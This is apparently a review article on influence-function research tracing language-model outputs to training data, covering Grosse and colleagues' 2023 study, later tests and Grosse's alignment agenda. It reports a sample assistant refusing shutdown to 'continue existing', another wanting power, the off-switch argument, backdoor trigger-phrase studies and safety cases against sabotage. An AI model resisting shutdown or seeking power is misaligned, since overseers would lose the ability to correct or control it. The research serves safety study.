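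For simple facts, the most influential training sequences were relevant even in the smallest model. Larger models differed from it when a query required reasoning or a particular tone, and when the query and the training sequences were in different languages. The researchers translated two queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the English sequences that had ranked highest for the original queries. These sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size.

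EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each score splits into contributions from each layer. Averaged over 50 queries, the contributions were spread nearly evenly across the layers. The upper layers contributed more for facts and quotations, and the middle layers contributed more for mathematics, code and translation. Counting only the middle layers gave the most abstract matches. For the inflation query, the top sequence by that measure never mentioned the Consumer Price Index but discussed trade deficits, incomes and consumer confidence.

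The displayed examples look more relevant than the raw results. Grosse and colleagues left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and said they didn't know whether such results were errors. For some queries they also showed the second, third or fourth result instead of the first. They published less selective lists as well, with summaries by paid readers. In the largest model's list for the query about the first US president, the top entry is about the television series *Doctor Who*. The readers still judged most of the sequences they saw to be relevant, and the trend with model size recurs across many queries, so selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

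### The shutdown query

In this query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would "prefer to continue existing".

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but little else. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another said that an Israeli government without a majority had no right "to continue existing".

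For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that its human companions are leaving and asks why. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The top ten also included a chatbot's stock replies about emotions, a home assistant that overrules its owner, and aliens deciding whether to let humanity live. At least three of the ten have no clear connection to survival or AI, and one of these, a commentary on a US intelligence report, shares the words "the continuation of" with the query. Matching by wording was less common in the larger model, but it still occurred.

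Grosse and colleagues inferred that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data, at a more abstract level than copying sentences. They argued that if the refusal had come from planning, training text about complex plans should have ranked highly, and they saw none. They called this weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many examples that no single one stands out. They preferred imitation because it was the simpler explanation.

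Their conclusion is reasonable for the models of that time, but the method is poorly suited to detecting the alternative. It misses kinds of learning that require several layers to change together, which planning might well involve. The influential text is also ambiguous. For a related query, in which the assistant says that it wants power and resources, the top displayed sequence contains the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch, since it can't fetch coffee once switched off. A model could learn from this how people expect a dangerous AI to talk, or it could learn the argument itself, and the influence score would be the same.

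### Word order and the reversal curse

In the results for the query about the first president, the researchers noticed that phrases like "first President of the United States" always came before "George Washington" in the influential text. They tested this with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", by writing possible training sentences and computing their influence. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last, but putting the name first reduced the influence sharply. The remaining influence came from the name alone, since deleting the phrase about the presidency from the reversed sentence changed nothing.

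Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, a sequence of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116. The same text with each Mandarin sentence first scored 0.030. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English added 0.096 when it came first and only 0.010 when it came second.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that a transformer's lower layers represent words it has already read, while its upper layers form detailed predictions. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change what the lower layers represent about Washington, but not the upper layers, which must produce his name when the fact is reversed. They added that a full training run might still teach a model to reverse facts, through nonlinear changes that influence functions don't capture.

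*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. The model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, and gave the description from the name 50.0% of the time when the name had come first. In the reverse direction, accuracy was at most 0.1%, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The models could reverse a fact almost perfectly if it appeared in the prompt, so the failure lay in what they retained from training.

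This is the best outside support for the 2023 paper, because it measures behavior after real training and doesn't rely on the PBRF or EK-FAC. The two studies also complement each other. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial facts, while the influence results concern pretraining and extend to translation, but come from private models. The two groups ran their experiments separately but were in touch, and each thanks a member of the other for comments in its paper.

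More recent work fits the idea of separate storage. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary next-word training gave nearly 0% accuracy on reversed facts. Training a similar model to fill in hidden words as well raised this to 45.0% on the invented celebrities, but only if the hidden words included those the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if it had stored them as two facts.

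### The limits the researchers gave

The study covers only pretraining, so it can show how a response became one the model could give, but not why fine-tuning led the assistant to give that response rather than another. Anthropic hoped to extend the method to fine-tuning, which is harder to analyze because the result depends heavily on the path the optimizer takes and on what the model has already learned.

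The calculation also includes only the MLP layers, which process each token separately. It treats the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but the scores omit any learning in the attention layers.

The search covered only part of the training data, so it may have missed more influential sequences. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* later reduced this problem with a method that can search more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without filtering them first, about 30 times the minimum amount of text searched in the 2023 paper.

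An influence function is a linear estimate around the final parameters, so it cannot represent the formation of new circuits or a large reorganization of what a model has learned. This is the method's most basic limit, and more computing power alone won't remove it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raised a related objection in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

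## Later tests of influence functions and Grosse's alignment research, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Grosse co-authored a paper on each of two weaknesses in the 2023 method. The first is that an influence function uses only a model's final parameters, so it doesn't account for how training reached them. The second is that comparing queries with billions of tokens of text takes a great deal of computing time.

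### Following the path of training

Unrolled differentiation traces a training example's effect through to the final model. If the example changes the parameters slightly at one step, each later step of gradient descent multiplies that change by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. The resulting product is the change in the final parameters. The method works even if the model hasn't converged, but it requires the parameters from every step. The largest model on which anyone was known to have used it exactly had 300,000 parameters.

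*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, a method that approximates unrolled differentiation with much less computation. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Along a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps with learning rate η multiplies any earlier parameter shift by exp(−ηKσ). An example used during the segment shifts the parameters along that direction in proportion to its gradient times (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

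With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, that multiplier is 1.0 for a curvature of 1 and 9.5 for a curvature of 0.01. An undamped influence function would use 1/σ, which gives 1 and 100. The 100 is far too high because training stopped long before the parameters could move that far in such a flat direction. Adding damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, changes the values to 0.91 and 9.1. An ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly equivalent to SOURCE with a single segment. The 2023 paper used a rule of thumb to set the damping constant, which in this comparison reflects how long training ran.

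Segments also account for training in stages. If a model learns from one dataset and then another, the final effect of an example from the first dataset is its effect at the end of the first stage, reduced by training on the second.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by comparing its predictions with the results of retraining instead of with the PBRF. They trained models on 100 random subsets of the data, averaged the results over several random seeds, and checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the ranking of the results. The models ranged from 560,000 to 120 million parameters. SOURCE beat influence functions and the other methods when each method used a single trained model. With ten models each, it came first on every task except one image dataset. Its lead was clearest on models trained for only three epochs or on two datasets in turn, where influence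 functions should be less accurate.

When the researchers removed one example instead of a large group, the correlations dropped sharply for every method. This work therefore only partly answers the retraining objection. Attribution can predict the effect of removing half the data, but the randomness of training still mostly obscures the effect of removing one document.

SOURCE requires as much computation as one EK-FAC influence function for each saved checkpoint, so it took six times as much in the paper's experiments, which used six checkpoints. In the acknowledgments, Grosse "acknowledges support from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program", which is the clearest link to his chair. The 2022 paper had credited only federal money through CIFAR. Juhan Bae, the SOURCE paper's lead author, had separate funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

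### Storing gradients instead of recomputing them

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, addressed the amount of computation influence functions require. They wanted to measure how much each text contributes to a model's output so that companies could credit or pay the people who wrote it. This requires scoring the whole training set repeatedly, and EK-FAC has to recompute every training gradient for each new batch of queries because full gradients are too large to store.

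Compressed gradients would fit on a disk, but ordinary compression needs a matrix that would take 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. A layer's gradient is a sum of products, one for each token, of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The new method, LoGra, shrinks the input and the output gradient before multiplying them. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, shrinking both lists of 1,000 numbers to 64 reduces the layer's gradient from a million numbers to 4,096. The two matrices that do the shrinking have 128,000 entries together, while compressing the full gradient to the same size would take a matrix with about 4 billion.

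On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens of web text, LoGra compared about 79,000 pairs of queries and training texts per second, while EK-FAC compared 12. Choe and colleagues estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on a high-end graphics processor to score the same text for 256 queries. LoGra needed 3.5 terabytes of storage and was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in retraining tests on small models. The paper's acknowledgments do not mention CIFAR or the chair.

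Attribution has required less and less computation since then. *dattri-LLM*, a software library by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses four processors to run several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest model in the 2023 paper. It is therefore now harder to establish whether the scores are right than to compute them.

### The case that influence functions fail

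Li and colleagues gave the bluntest negative answer in 2024. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on data where they thought they knew which examples were relevant. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, and the goal was to find which had caused a harmful answer. In another, the goal was to find training examples of the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic. The last task used backdoors, which are phrases that make a model misbehave, and the goal was to find the training examples that contained the phrase in the query.

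They compared three gradient-based methods with a much simpler one, which picks the training example whose internal representation in the model most resembles the query's. The figures are the percentage of queries for which the top result was of the right kind:

| Task | Llama 2, gradient-based | Llama 2, representations | Mistral, gradient-based | Mistral, representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
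| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5–92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 | 10.0–21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 | 35.5–43.8 | 92.2 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0–39.0 | 100 | 32.0–54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0–99.0 | 100 | 94.0–96.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, one trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0 | 100 | 79.0–82.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6 | 100 | 16.3–20.0 | 95.7 |

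An example can resemble the query without having caused the answer, so these tests could favor the simpler method. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining on the examples each method selected. On emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation produced better models, which suggests that the gradient-based methods were missing useful data.

Li and colleagues gave three causes. The first is approximation error, and their account of it is specific to fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters. The Hessian of those parameters has few directions with much curvature, so the damping term outweighs it and the inverse is close to a constant. The method then reduces to comparing raw gradients, which explains why methods with and without the Hessian scored so similarly. This explanation doesn't carry over well to the 2023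 paper, where EK-FAC and the plain gradient comparison retrieved visibly different text, so the curvature made some difference. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC.

Uncertain convergence is a wider problem. The researchers found that accuracy fluctuated during fine-tuning, when it is hard to say which set of parameters is final. Large models rarely reach a minimum in pretraining either. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) does not assume that they do, but it measures a narrower effect than retraining would.

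They considered the most fundamental cause to be that a change in parameters need not match a change in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This objection is weaker than it appears, because an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the query, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. Two changes of equal length can therefore have opposite scores. The older worry remains that a straight-line estimate misses behavior that changes abruptly, and it applies to pretraining as much as to fine-tuning.

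### A controlled test on pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues judged their 2023 results mostly by reading the highly ranked texts. A text about survival looks like a plausible source for a model's plea not to be shut down, but no one had removed such texts from the training data to see whether the plea went away. The experiment in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to that test.

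The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and each method searched about 5 million sentences.

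Most of the reported scores compare influence on a correct sentence with influence on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". In the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten results had the target property for sentences like "There are few cars". The highest share was about 51% for word order in questions and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negative, and 30% for reflexives like "himself". For facts, it was 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

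K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions and came close to the best method on facts, while comparing gradients without curvature was consistently weakest. These results support the curvature approximation chosen in 2023, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC, and left it out. Simple word matching found the relevant reflexive sentences every time.

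Many of the misses were related to the construction but didn't contain it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of these results may accurately reflect how the model learned. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the model must have learned much of its factual knowledge from other text.

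This suggests that the text ranked highly in the 2023 paper was probably relevant to the answer, but may not have the feature that a reader notices in it. The 2023 paper also ranked text by its influence on a single completion, without subtracting its influence on a wrong counterpart. For reflexives and words like "anymore", Sindlinger and colleagues found that this simpler ranking wasn't enough to bring up the right sentences. Few of the interesting 2023 queries have an obvious counterpart, since no minimal change turns a refusal to be shut down into consent and keeps everything else the same.

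The models here were far smaller than those of 2023 and came from a single random seed. Larger models might give better results or just more abstract ones. Precision on reflexives was higher with less training data, because the better-trained models drew on a wider range of related sentences. That fits the 2023 finding that influence becomes more abstract with scale, and it means a falling score on this test doesn't always indicate a worse method.

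### Methods that disagree

If two methods estimate the same thing, they should rank the training data similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, which relied on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks each and ranked 1,000 documents for every combination.

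Methods of different kinds mostly disagreed. One measure was how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for word matching and text embeddings.

Even influence functions and plain gradient comparisons had almost no correlation across full rankings, although each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. However, the prediction test is lenient because it fits a separate predictor for each query and allows a negative weight, so a perfectly reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable.

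The study measures agreement, so it can't show which method is right, but it casts doubt on the word-matching filter in the 2023 paper. If shared words are a poor guide to gradients, that filter probably discarded influential text, as Grosse and his colleagues had feared. The disagreement also changes how the results of Li and colleagues should be interpreted. Representations may be better at finding examples of the same kind but a poor way to estimate the effect of training on them.

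### Errors along the path

SOURCE belongs to a family of methods that follow training step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues measured where such methods go wrong. They removed an example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run exactly, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. Replaying the run exactly avoids the randomness that makes ordinary retraining tests unreliable.

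The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. Existing formulas describe plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. Accounting for this raised the Spearman correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate, and from 0.330 to 0.665 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.276 on the Llama model. Errors also grew with the number of steps left in the run, because each step adds a small error.

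Deng and colleagues tested an older method from this family, not SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues had extended to optimizers like Adam. But the remaining error comes from the linear approximation that all these methods share. Pretraining a large model takes many more steps than any run in the study, so following the training path may not recover the effect of a document seen early in training. The 2023 calculation, which ignores the path, can show which texts matter to the finished model, but these results give little reason to use it to explain how the model developed during training.

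### Changing the data and training again

The most direct way to test influence scores is to act on them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used EK-FAC to find the training text that leads a model to form induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. The researchers replaced the usual query with a measure of how well a head continues such patterns, and restricted the calculation to that head's parameters.

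They then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters over the period when the heads normally form. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. Much of the influential text was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code.

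This is good causal evidence that EK-FAC scores can identify text that matters during pretraining, and it covers attention heads, which the 2023 paper treated as fixed. But the models trained with and without the influential samples ended up with heads of similar strength, so the samples only changed how fast the model learned the skill. The high influence scores in the 2023 paper could also reflect only a change in speed, because a model trained without its most influential science fiction might have picked up the same behavior from other texts.

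*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result for fine-tuning. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining substantially reduced the bad behavior. However, half of the data was bad, the same proportion at which the methods tested by Li and colleagues worked well. The two studies are compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect the standard method to find a few bad examples in a large clean dataset.

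### From training dynamics to alignment

Grosse was interested in AI safety before these papers. He was still an assistant professor when he wrote, in an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that he planned to put as much of his effort into safety as he could without lowering the standard of his research. His group was then working on games that train a network to give answers another network can easily check. The group also planned to study when a trained network might develop an optimization process with its own goals.

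Grosse's homepage now describes the move as under way. His earlier research used an understanding of training to make networks learn faster and generalize better, and he is now applying the same understanding to alignment. He explains the change by the speed of AI progress, which makes alignment seem to him "the most important thing we can be working on now". The page lists four questions:

- how to find efficiently which training examples caused a surprising behavior, so that researchers can then study the mechanism
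- how to assure the safety of systems capable of strategic deception
- how to get reliable information from models that people don't fully trust
- how to remove dangerous or unwanted information from a trained model

He works on the first of these at Anthropic. The question is phrased more modestly than much of the debate over influence functions. Attribution is framed as a way to choose what to investigate next, and a list of ten texts can be good enough for that even if only three are relevant.

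Grosse's AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences supports work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The project aims to work out which properties of a model a given stage of training has changed, and to either find rare behaviors, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or put an upper bound on their probability.

Grosse's 2024 sketches of components for such safety cases include an argument from interpretability and one from training incentives. The first depends on looking inside a model for signs of the reasoning that deliberate sabotage would require. Finding none is reassuring only if the tools would have detected such reasoning. The second depends on showing that training gave the model no incentive to learn sabotage, but models can learn things that their training didn't directly reward. Attribution could help with the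 incentive argument by tracing a worrying behavior to a particular training stage or dataset, but 30% precision on reflexive pronouns is far below what a safety case would need.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Ordinary testing is poor at measuring rare behavior. If a model produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a thousand tests will almost certainly miss it. Passing all n tests shows only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes around 3 million tests.

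A more efficient approach is to sample from a distribution q that favors harmful answers, then correct for the bias by weighting each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model. If q produces a one-in-a-million answer half the time, its weight is 0.000002. Averaging over all samples gives the correct probability of 0.000001, and a handful of samples is enough.

Finding q is hard because a language model writes one token at a time and the harm may not be apparent until the end. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo addresses this by extending many partial answers at once. After each token, it scores them with a twist function, which estimates how likely each is to end in harm, then copies the high-scoring ones and drops the rest.

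Suppose a model begins an answer with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 99% of the time. Harm follows "Sure" one time in a thousand and "Sorry" one time in a million. The total probability of harm is then about 11 in a million, and 91% of it comes from answers that begin with "Sure". An exact twist function would therefore start 91% of the samples with "Sure" instead of 1%.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), by Stephen Zhao, Grosse and others, applied this method to language models, using a twist function learned from data. Their 2025 follow-up paper uses the same kind of search during training to find undesirable outputs and make them less likely.

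A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper limit on the probability of harmful answers, which this estimate doesn't provide. The estimate is right on average even when the twist function is poor, and since it can't be negative, it exceeds ten times the true probability at most 10% of the time. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one may only mean that the search missed a whole class of harmful answers.
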